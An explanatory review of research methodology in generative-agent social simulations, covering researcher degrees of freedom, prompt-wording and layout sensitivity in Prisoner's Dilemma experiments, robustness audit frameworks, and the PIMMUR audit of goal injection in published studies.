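# Researcher choices and selective reporting in generative-agent studies

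## What a generative-agent study is and what its authors choose

A generative-agent study is a computer experiment in which researchers record what a group of simulated characters does in a shared artificial world. These characters are called generative agents. A large language model produces each agent's speech and actions from a text prompt that describes the agent and its surroundings and includes some of its stored memories. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Generative Agents*, which presented Smallville, a town of 25 agents modelled on the computer game The Sims.

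Later worlds run longer and give their agents more to do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five worlds for 15 days of real time, each with a different model or mix of models, and reported outcomes ranging from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. The literature is also growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi et al., 2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" at the end of March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year.

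### One agent, one step

The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state between calls to the model.

One of Smallville's agents is John Lin, a pharmacist. The researchers wrote his persona, a paragraph about his job, family and neighbors. The program splits it at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of his first memories. Late one simulated afternoon, John is home early and his son Eddy is out for a short walk. The program records this as an observation, then searches John's memory for anything relevant to Eddy. The rule for picking memories is called retrieval. Here it finds that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden while thinking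 about it. The program puts a summary of John's persona, the time of day, his current activity, the observation and the retrieved memories into one prompt, which ends with the question of whether John should react and how.

The model's answer is that John could ask about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan for the rest of the day and calls the model again for his opening line. That line is a new event for Eddy, so the program assembles a prompt for him in the same way.

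Actions on objects work similarly. A server records where each agent is, what it is doing and which object it is using. If an agent outputs that she is making espresso for a customer, another call to the model generates the coffee machine's new state, and the server updates it to "brewing coffee". The server then sends each agent a list of everything within a preset visual range, and the next step begins. One output from the model can therefore enter several other agents' prompts a moment later. Park and colleagues add that verbs like "decides" and "invites" are shorthand and don't imply human-like agency.

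Emergence World uses the same loop with more components. Each agent's role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, is written in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every call. There are three separate memory stores, and an agent acts by calling one of more than 120 software tools. The code enforces the environment's rules. For example, a vote fails unless the agent is at the town hall, whatever the model has written.

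### Runs, seeds and emergent behavior

A run is one simulation of a world from its starting conditions to its end. The two-day simulation of Smallville's 25 agents is one run, and each of Akkil and colleagues' five worlds is also one run.

Two runs with identical settings can end differently. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program usually draws among them at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A small difference early in a run changes what other agents remember, which changes their later prompts. A seed is the number that fixes the random draws, though papers also write "five seeds" to mean five separate runs. Emergence World also feeds its agents live news and New York weather, so even with a fixed seed, a run can't be repeated with the same inputs unless the researchers record those feeds or switch them off.

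Emergent behavior is a group pattern that arises from agents' interactions and that nobody wrote into their instructions. The best-known example is Smallville's Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third agent. They did not script the invitations, the decorating or the date that Maria arranged. Twelve agents heard about the party and five came. Park and colleagues call such behavior "emergent rather than pre-programmed". Whether that description fits depends on where one draws the line between a seeded intention and its consequences.

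### What the authors decide

Each part of this apparatus involves a decision, and the decisions come in roughly the same order in every study.

| Stage | What the authors decide | What Park and colleagues did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Persona, wording, format, and how much of the expected result the instructions already contain | One paragraph per agent; an intention to hold a party for one of them |
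| Memory | What the program stores and which memories it retrieves | Retrieval by recency, importance and relevance |
| World | Available actions, visibility, resources, penalties, timing | A village with homes, shops and a cafe; a preset visual range |
| Measures | What counts as the outcome | Interviews asking each agent whether it knew of the party |
| Runs | How many worlds, for how long | One community over two game days |
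| Episodes | Which events to describe | The party and a campaign for mayor |

Another researcher could have filled in the right-hand column differently and defended every entry. Researchers also choose the model, which affects every row, and smaller settings that readers rarely think about. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty such choices, including what to do when a model refuses to answer, how often to retry a failed call, and how to turn free text into codes that a computer can count.

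To test how much these choices matter, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues built a simulated social network and varied seven settings, including the base model, the number of agents (from 64 to 4,096), the pattern of who follows whom, and the presence of a biased news account. Each setting had two to four options, which allowed 1,024 combinations. Across 595 runs with randomly drawn settings, the base model mattered most. It accounted for about 27% of the variation in how easily a classifier could recognize the agents' posts as machine-written, and for 9% of the variation in how far opinions converged or split. The news account had no measurable effect on any outcome. The effects of some settings were additive, while those of others depended on the model or the size of the population. Not every choice puts the results at risk, but a reader cannot tell from a description of the design which ones do.

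### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists faced this problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as whether to collect more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. Few researchers make all of these decisions beforehand, and several options are usually defensible.

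"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment designed to support a false claim, to show how researchers' choices can produce false findings. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth date and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were on average nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040, below the customary threshold of .05). The participants were real and the statistical methods were legitimate.

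They then simulated the mechanism with random data that contained no effect. A test at the .05 level should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two correlated measures or their average. It was 7.7% when the researcher added ten observations per group whenever the first result was not significant, 11.7% when they could choose whether and how to control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four would find a "significant" effect in 61% of cases.

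These choices have counterparts in a simulated town, where researchers can add a second definition of cooperation, do a few more runs after an uninteresting first batch, or leave a language model out of the comparison. The 61% figure does not carry over, because it is specific to a design with 20 observations per group. Smallville's community results are counts from a single run, with no significance test and so no error rate to compute. Such choices can bias the conclusions in the same way, but there is no estimate of how much.

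None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right decision, combined with an ordinary wish to find something. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same problem can arise even when a researcher performs only one analysis. Write *y* for the data, φ for the analytic choices and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who "fishes" computes *T*(*y*; φ*ⱼ*) for many different φ*ⱼ* and reports the best. Gelman and Loken worry about a case between these two, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the researcher runs a single test but would have chosen its details differently if the data had been different.

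In Gelman and Loken's example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test framed around health care, and Republicans on one framed around the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men may be more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test and feels no temptation to fish for a result. Gelman and Loken regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because people who know they did not fish conclude that the problem does not affect them.

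An open-ended simulation makes it easy to decide what counts as evidence after seeing the results. Suppose a team expects its agents to develop norms and reads in the log that they greet each other before ordering coffee. The team counts the greetings and reports a norm. If the agents had shared food instead, the team would have counted that. The team performed only one analysis and hid nothing, but it could have found a norm in almost any log.

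### Why the problem is sharper with AI agents, and what expense does to it

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are cheap to repeat and give researchers many configurations they could defend. Experiments on people are also flexible, but recruitment, payment and ethical review make each extra attempt expensive. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to adjust. With AI agents, another configuration may take seconds and cost a few cents. A dozen prompt wordings, three models and three settings for temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is) make 108 versions before the researcher has chosen an outcome measure, and the published paper need not mention more than one of them. In a demonstration by Vaccaro, 2,430 defensible versions of one simple experiment gave conflicting results, some in one direction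 and some in the other.

Researchers also adjust their procedures for a practical reason. According to a May 2025 post signed Jessica on Andrew Gelman's blog, language models are so sensitive to prompts that researchers who repeat human experiments with them often have to change the procedure to get reasonably robust results. This is sensible engineering, but it also means searching among possible procedures.

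The economist John Horton and colleagues instead saw little benefit in preregistration, the practice of publicly fixing one's methods before collecting data, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how many alternatives researchers tried, so something else now has to. This seems right about authors. Low cost does let skeptical readers run the alternatives themselves, a remedy they lack with human experiments, but Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers often will.

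Only short experiments with one or a few agents are cheap. Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of how agents' values shape a community, used 1.14 million model requests and 1.32 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for 312 runs. Each run averaged over four million tokens, for a community of about 16 living agents and 46 steps. Small models reduce the cost, and each of the 595 social-network runs that used them took between 2 and 11 hours on a single graphics processor. But when a world must run for 15 days in real time with commercial models, researchers have a reason to run it only once.

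The expense of a large simulation limits authors' choices less than one might hope. They can still tune prompts on a handful of agents before the long run starts, and afterward they can analyze the log in as many ways as they like at almost no cost. They give up the repeated runs that would show whether the outcome was typical, so a large simulation can leave them with many choices of design and analysis but a sample of only one run.

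### Two uses of the results

People first used these studies to learn about humans, with agents as stand-ins, and more recently to learn about AI itself. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes the appeal of agents as flexible substitutes for people where real experiments would be costly, slow or ethically constrained, for instance in policy analysis or the study of opinion. Companies may also soon have many copies of one model trading, negotiating or sharing work, and a simulation might show how such a population behaves. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, want researchers to study these populations in their own right.

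The same observation can be an error in a study that simulates people and a finding in a study of how copies of a model behave together. Smallville's agents, for example, were too agreeable. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions for her party that did not suit her character, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests.

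Claims about people need to be validated against data from people, and a match at the group level may not be enough. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that a model can reproduce a collective outcome without making decisions as humans do. Such a match may help forecast a similar outcome under similar conditions, but it is a poor basis for explaining the outcome or designing an intervention.

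Claims about AI populations need a simulation that resembles the system in question, with the same model version, tools and instructions, and a result that holds when the simulation is rerun. They do not need a human benchmark, but resemblance is also hard to achieve. Lee and colleagues argue that a real society of agents requires individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, and that existing systems have only some of these. In their view, Smallville's agents had cooperative goals and were too few.

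Copies of one model also raise the question of how many independent observations a study has. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started groups of eight identical agents, gave each agent a private briefing, and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds about dividing a budget. Before and after, every agent answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In both scenarios tested, the answers shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than those of agents that had the same briefings but no conversation. Agents that wrote alone for the same number of model calls shifted about 0.7 points more than the agents with briefings only, and the difference between talking and writing alone was small enough to be chance. Interaction itself may therefore matter less than the paper's title suggests.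 Zheng and colleagues are still right to count a run as one observation of how such a world turns out, even if it has a thousand agents, because agents in one run share a history and influence each other.

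## Choosing the wording and format of prompts

Most of an agent's prompt can be worded or formatted in several ways that a person would read as equivalent. A persona can be a paragraph or a list, and the rules of a game can call the selfish move "defect" or "exploit". Researchers who try only one version are assuming that the choice doesn't affect the resulting society.

For single models answering single questions, the evidence on that assumption is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which small changes moved test scores, including a study that altered only separators, capitals and spacing. Another study ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. With the older model Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw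 or Artifact?*, trace much of this variation to the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers wrong because they used a synonym. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in any of four models when questions were reworded. A separate model rewrote 285 questions about what to put first, such as whether to put a watercolor or a dog first when rain starts falling on both, and the comparison used the 262 rewrites that passed screening by two judges.

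A simulated society adds something that these tests lack, because one agent's answer becomes part of another agent's prompt.

### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Within a round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who cooperate for all ten rounds finish with 30 points each, compared with 10 each if both defect throughout.

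Both players were agents with the same model and persona. The persona described a strategic participant who wants to maximize long-term payoff, studies the opponent for exploitable patterns and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as a list of four bullet points and as a table with four rows. They ran each version 30 times and counted each run as one observation.

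On GPT-5.2, agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose persona. The gap was about 77 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 on DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same game, gives the underlying cooperation rates for GPT-5.2 as 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullets, a difference of 75.2 points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). A researcher could have published a paper saying that language models cooperate readily, or one saying the opposite, depending on whether they happened to write the persona in prose or bullets.

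The three versions do not match word for word. In the prose, the agent should seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". The table contains the same four phrases as the list, with a label in front of each ("Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy", "Style"), yet GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated about 97% of the time, 74 points more than with the list. For this model, then, the layout and four short labels made the difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list and the table gave almost the same result and prose differed from both, which fits an effect of the rewording better. Either pattern would have been hard to predict from reading the prompts.

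A prompt's layout could also make agents look less cooperative by causing more malformed answers. The program requests each move in JSON, a structured text format, and records a defection if it cannot read the answer after one retry. It logs these failures, so counting them for each layout would show whether this happened.

### Describing the same game in moral terms

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and the payoffs fixed and changed how the instructions described the game. The neutral version names the Prisoner's Dilemma and offers the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moralized version drops the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". In the follow-up, they report that the moralized version raised cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 points and raised it by 2.2 points on DeepSeek V3.2. The changes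 on Claude Haiku 4.5 (up 0.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (down 9.0) could be due to chance. A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 could easily have concluded that moral language makes AI agents more cooperative in general.

These figures show a second effect of wording, which neither paper discusses. Cooperation cannot exceed 100%, so a rise of 19.3 points means the neutral instructions gave at most 80.7% cooperation. Yet the same prose persona gave 98.2% in the experiment on layouts, probably because the two experiments used different neutral instructions. In the printed template for the basic game, the agent's instruction is to choose "a reasonable action", while in the framing experiment's neutral text, its goal is to maximize total points. If this difference is the cause, two descriptions that both look neutral produced cooperation rates at least 17 points apart, nearly as far apart as those for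 the neutral and moralized descriptions.

The story around a game affected earlier models even more strongly. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the cooperation rates off the published charts of a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials when the Prisoner's Dilemma was presented as a business meeting between chief executives, but in 98.7% when it was presented as a conversation between friends.

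The way a game is framed affects people too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name was community-oriented or market-oriented. A model that cooperates more under moral language may therefore be reproducing a human tendency. No comparable finding is known for people who read their instructions as a bulleted list.

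### Beyond one game

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two players and two moves, so its results might be unusually sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For a broader test, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic social-science experiments in *Bias Cascade* and checked whether each treatment moved the group in the same direction as in the human study. Their score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so it runs from −1 to 1. GLM-5.3, the best of the eight models they tested, scored 0.453.

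They then wrote five paraphrases of the role instruction that all the agents share and changed nothing else. The score fell to 0.220 with the worst paraphrase and rose to 0.593 with the best. This range of 0.373 is wider than the 0.313 gap between the best and worst of the eight models under the original wording. With the worst paraphrase, GLM-5.3 would have come sixth. Doubling the number of agents or adding background information made no significant difference.

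Zheng, Yao and colleagues report results for only the best and worst of their five paraphrases, and they compute each confidence interval as if that paraphrase were the only one tested. Picking the extremes makes both shifts look more certain than they are. The range is still informative, because a researcher free to choose among the five wordings could have reported either result.

### How a small difference could grow

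Ye and colleagues call their result a butterfly effect and propose a mechanism for it. Suppose the bulleted persona makes an agent slightly more likely to defect in round 2. If the agent defects, its partner's prompt for round 3 will show that the partner cooperated and received nothing. This makes the partner more likely to defect, and that defection then appears in the first agent's prompt for round 4. Over ten rounds, this feedback could make two societies very different even though their prompts differed only slightly.

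To see whether interaction has this effect, they also had single agents play against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. In the follow-up they compare the two settings with a simple measure. Let Δ*ₒ* be the change in cooperation from one layout to the other against program *o*. Sensitivity against fixed opponents is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign:

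*S*(fixed) = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4

Sensitivity between two agents, *S*(pair), is the size of the same change when both players are language models. The difference *A* = *S*(pair) − *S*(fixed) is positive if the layout has a larger effect when agents play each other. The table gives both sensitivities in percentage points.

| Layouts compared | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
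| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose and bullets | Fixed programs | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose and bullets | Another agent | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Prose and table | Fixed programs | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose and table | Another agent | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

When prose is compared with bullets, three of the four models fit the proposal that interaction magnifies the effect of layout. When prose is compared with a table, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show the opposite. The gap between these layouts is large when an agent faces a fixed program, but when two agents interact, it nearly disappears on GPT-5.2 and shrinks to a third of its size on Claude. Interaction changes how much layout matters but does not reliably magnify its effect, and Ye and colleagues describe both amplification and attenuation.

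It is harder to say whether feedback causes these changes, because the two settings differ in more than the opponent's behavior. The prompt for the single-agent game describes the opponent as following a fixed policy unknown to the agent, while the prompt for the two-agent game describes the other player as another model with the same prompt framing. An agent might well treat a copy of itself differently from a fixed-policy opponent, even before either player has acted.

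The published numbers suggest that this happened. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points per round more than agents with the prose persona. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap, and the agents with the table persona must have defected in every round, including the first. In pairs, agents with the table persona cooperated in about 97% of rounds, so at most about 30% of them can have defected in round 1. Agents have no feedback in round 1 because nobody has moved yet, so the difference in that round must come from the text of the prompt.

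The experiment shows that the effect of a layout depends on who the opponent is, or on what the prompt says about the opponent. A cleaner test of feedback would describe the opponent the same way in both settings and report Tit-for-Tat separately, because the other three programs do not respond to the agent's moves.

Although the mechanism is unsettled, researchers who find no difference between two wordings with a single agent cannot assume that a group will also behave the same way under both. In the table, changing the wording shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's result by only 7 points against fixed programs but by 36 points in pairs.

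Zheng, Yao and colleagues prove with a small example that two players' individual choice rates can stay the same while their joint behavior changes. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random. In a second round, the first player repeats the earlier choice, and the second player, who has seen it, either copies it or picks the opposite. Each player chooses 1 half the time in both rounds, whichever rule the second player follows. But in the second round, the players always match if the second player copies and never match if the second player picks the opposite. Their example compares humans with models, but it applies equally to one model given two wordings of a prompt.

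### Matching the check to the claim

Ye and colleagues conclude that a scientific claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. They separate two kinds of change that a researcher can make when checking a result. A design change alters the simulated world, for example by using another model, connecting the agents differently or letting them remember more. A representation change alters only how the prompt presents that world, for example by turning a persona from prose into bullet points. They think researchers overlook representation changes more easily, because most studies assume that equivalent texts will have equivalent effects.

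Their taxonomy, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), lists what to vary under each heading. The design part has eight dimensions, which run from the individual agent (model, persona, beliefs, memory) through interaction (who acts when, and how the researchers intervene) to the whole system (network structure, population size). The representation part has five:

- the format of a text, such as prose, list or table
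- the order and placement of instructions, such as whether an agent should update its opinion before or after it replies
- the choice among words meant to be equivalent, such as calling agents "A" and "B" or "Alice" and "Bob"
- the form in which the prompt shows past events
- the way an interaction opens and who speaks first

Telling the two kinds of change apart takes judgment. One of their examples of a representation change is swapping "Left" for "Democrat" in a persona, but many readers would say this changes who the agent is.

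How much checking a result needs depends mainly on the kind of claim it is used to support. An exploratory claim, which proposes a hypothesis or illustrates something that could happen, needs only enough checking to show that it does not depend on one prompt, seed or model. A mechanism claim explains why an outcome occurs, for instance that like-minded contacts cause polarization, and must hold under plausible alternatives for the persona, memory, interaction rules, environment and measures. Policy claims, which concern what an intervention would do, need the most checking because readers may take them as predictions about the real world. Ye and colleagues also ask for more checking when a simulation is open-ended or when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in public health.

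### Auditing one claim

The proposed Social Simulation Audit Card applies these ideas in five steps. The researcher states the claim, sorts the possible changes, registers the planned tests and the criterion for passing them, reports the results, and limits the claim to what they support. Besides classifying each change as design or representation, the researcher judges whether it is "context-relevant", meaning it corresponds to something that matters in the human situation or in social theory, or "context-irrelevant", meaning it is only a detail of implementation.

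The card ends with one of four verdicts on the claim. A claim is robust if it passes every test and the tests were broad and precise enough. It is scope-limited if it holds under only some of the relevant conditions, such as when an echo chamber forms only in some network structures. It is implementation-sensitive if irrelevant details substantially change the conclusion, and inconclusive if the test results are insufficient to decide.

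A researcher might claim that two GPT-5.2 agents with a payoff-maximizing persona settle into stable cooperation over ten rounds. The researcher must first define what would count as preserving this claim, for example that no irrelevant change moves the cooperation rate by more than ten percentage points. Changing the persona's layout is a representation change, and it is irrelevant because layout plays no part in any theory of cooperation. Switching between a moral and a neutral description of the game is also a representation change, but it is relevant because people respond to the difference. The format of the game history is irrelevant. Before running anything, the researcher records these decisions, the alternative texts, the model and the number of runs.

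Ye and colleagues found that changing the history format moved cooperation by at most 6.2 points, which is small enough for the claim to pass. Describing the game in moralized terms moved it by 19.3 points, so any statement of the claim has to specify how the instructions described the game. Changing the persona from prose to bullets moved it by 75.2 points, so the claim fails. It is therefore implementation-sensitive, as Ye and colleagues also conclude. The researcher can still report that GPT-5.2 agents nearly always cooperated under one prose persona and one set of instructions, but can't make a general statement about how cooperative GPT-5.2 is, let alone language models as a whole.

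The ten-point tolerance is made up for this example, and Ye and colleagues do not specify one in their audit. On DeepSeek V3.2, the largest shifts were 7.7 points for persona layout and 8.8 for the description of the game, so both would pass at a tolerance of ten and fail at five. A researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing the data could choose one that gives the verdict they want. The card therefore helps only if the researcher fixes the criterion beforehand.

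### Two objections and the cost of an answer

One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices. Surveys depend on sampling and phrasing, and older agent-based models, whose agents follow hand-written rules, depend on their starting parameters. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have built routines for handling this, such as cross-validation in machine learning and multiverse analysis in social science, while simulations with language models have no shared routine yet. The reply is sound, although prompts pose a harder problem than most. A statistician can often list the reasonable ways to treat an outlier, but nobody can do the same for writing a persona, so an audit of wording covers only a sample of the options.

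Another objection is that language-model agents are not people, so even a perfectly stable result provides no evidence about human society, and researchers should use simulations only to generate hypotheses. Ye and colleagues partly agree. They think a result that holds across different wordings and models deserves more weight than one that does not, but is still weaker than evidence from human subjects. They add that, despite this objection, researchers already use such simulations to test public-health and platform policies.

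The most practical objection to testing alternative prompts is the number of model calls it takes. A Prisoner's Dilemma with two agents and ten rounds takes 20 calls, so 30 runs of each of three layouts on four models take 7,200. *Human Values Matter* reports about 3,650 calls per run for a community simulation, and at that rate 30 runs of each of three layouts would take about 330,000 calls on a single model. Ye and colleagues respond that nobody has to test everything. Exploratory work needs little testing, and other researchers can focus on the changes most likely to undermine their particular claim and state which ones they left out.

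This is reasonable, but it assumes that researchers know which prompt choices are likely to change the results. Before the experiment, few would have expected bullet points to matter more than the moral description of the game. For a large simulation, a fair compromise might be to try several wordings in small groups of interacting agents, then repeat the full run with the two whose results differ most.

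### What to look for in a paper

Readers need the prompts verbatim, including the persona, the instructions, the description of the other agents and the required answer format. A summary such as "we told agents to maximize their payoff" fits all three personas that Ye and colleagues tested. Without the full text, readers could not have noticed that the single-agent and two-agent prompts describe the opponent differently.

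The paper should also report results for several wordings, including any that gave intermediate results, and explain where the wordings came from. Authors who write their own alternatives can stop when they have found a few that agree. The procedure in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* leaves less room for this selection. One model wrote a single paraphrase of every question without answering it, and judges rejected any paraphrase that failed their criteria. The researchers did not repair rejected paraphrases or look at the tested models' answers when deciding which to keep.

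Finally, the authors should have used more than one family of models, especially if they write about "LLM agents" in general. In the social-network simulations by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the base model mattered more than any other setting. If Ye and colleagues had tested only DeepSeek V3.2, they would have found a gap of one point between prose and bullets and might have concluded that layout has little effect.

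A small gap does not always indicate reliability, either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 looked more stable than GPT-4 across their two stories largely because it seldom cooperated in either. If readers can see the cooperation rates as well as the differences between them, they can tell a steady strategy from one that hardly responds to the game.

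## Checking whether the instructions already contain the result

Rewording a prompt does not expose every fault in it. If the instructions tell agents to distrust anyone who disagrees with them, every faithful paraphrase will do the same, and the agents' distrust will look like a robust finding. A prompt can also resemble a famous experiment so closely that the model reproduces the published result. In both cases, a pattern that seems to arise among the agents may come from the researcher's expectations or the model's training data.

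### Six principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six requirements for simulations that support claims about human-like collective behavior. The researchers drew up the list after a pilot review of 39 papers, then used it to audit 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages below leave out studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
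| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt gives the setting and the available actions, with no push toward the expected behavior | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know the hypothesis, the design or the criteria for judging the outcome | 37.7% |
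| Realism | Claims of likeness to humans rest on data from humans, not only on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

Minimal-Control is meant to prevent goal injection, the practice of writing the behavior of interest into the prompt. The audit separates procedural instructions, which a simulation needs in order to run, from directives that push agents toward a trait or bias. An instruction violates Minimal-Control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. In a study of rumors, for example, the prompt has to tell agents to talk to their neighbors but not to be skeptical.

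The same text can be acceptable in one study and a fault in another. A study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number they have seen, must show agents the number but should not tell them to pay attention to it. Giving most agents selfish personas would spoil a general study of how groups share a common fund, but it would be right for a study of how selfish people treat one.

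Unawareness concerns whether the model knows the hypothesis being tested. Language models have been trained on descriptions of classic social science experiments and their results, so even a neutral prompt can give the hypothesis away. Psychologists have the same concern about human subjects, who may behave as they think the experimenter wants. In a 1959 study cited in the PIMMUR paper, Martin Orne found the effect of interest only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

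### What the audit counted

The researchers registered their plan publicly in June 2026 and amended it once before screening, mainly to replace one database and widen the search terms. They covered papers from December 2022 to May 2026. Of the 576 studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle and 14 met all six. The rest had no clear violation but left out information needed to judge them on all six.

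To test Unawareness, they gave each study's instructions to six recent models, told the models to forget those instructions, and asked what social phenomenon the user was studying. A correct answer had to name the phenomenon and describe how it works. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They identified the phenomenon in 84% of games with explicit payoffs, but in only 25% of open-ended societies, the category that includes Smallville.

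In the pilot review, older models had recognized 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but some of the increase may come from the papers, since the pilot used a different and much smaller set. Running old and new models on the same prompts would separate the two explanations.

The question in the recognition test, whether the instructions replicate a social experiment, also gives the model a hint. A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not do so while playing a character, and may not act differently if it does. Most of the six models were also newer than those that played the agents in the original studies.

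For Minimal-Control, the same six models read each study's instructions alongside its stated goal and looked for anything that could steer agents toward that goal. On average they flagged 50.6% of the instructions, but the rates varied widely, with Gemini 3.7 Flash flagging 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. The researchers compared the models' judgments with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 across models. The two human raters had also developed the principles, so this comparison is not fully independent.

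Several features of the method raise the count of violations. The models often treated personality traits as steering, although the rating prompt said personas were acceptable. A study failed if three of the six models objected, so a tie counted as a violation. Only 13% of hidden-role games such as Werewolf met Minimal-Control, and no purely competitive games such as poker did, even though lying in Werewolf and trying to win at poker are part of the game.

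The count may also be too low, because many papers published only part of their prompts, and the researchers suspect that studies with missing information comply less often than the others. The audit is good evidence that steering is common, but the true share could easily be higher or lower than one half.

### Five studies run again

The researchers also reproduced five published simulations and corrected the faults they saw, because an audit of prompts can't show what would have happened with better ones. They chose papers with complete released code, claims about human-like behavior, and a violation of Minimal-Control or Unawareness. This is a sensible way to find test cases, but it doesn't show how many of the other studies would fail. At least four of the reproductions used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o mini, which were old models by 2026.

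In the statistics given in *The PIMMUR Principles*, four of the reported patterns weakened and one survived. This is milder than the paper's summary that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse".

A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues simulated how a false news story spreads. In the reproduction, 30 agents with varied ages and personalities played 20 rounds, and two of them started with the story. In each round, every agent talked to three others, reflected on what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story. The original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias, favoring information that fits their existing beliefs, and that the agents should do the same.

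The researchers deleted this instruction and kept everything else the same. Across six stories with three runs each, the average share of agents who believed the story at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8%, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). When they repeated the comparison with reworded prompts, the difference was 16.1 points (8.2 to 24.1), so the effect does not depend on one phrasing.

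This is the most convincing of the five because so little changed between the two versions. The instruction clearly made the story spread further, though a third of the agents believed it even without it. It is less clear whether this undermines the original paper's conclusions. The claims the PIMMUR researchers quote are about how the spread of fake news varies with the topic and with agents' traits, and those patterns could hold even if overall belief fell.

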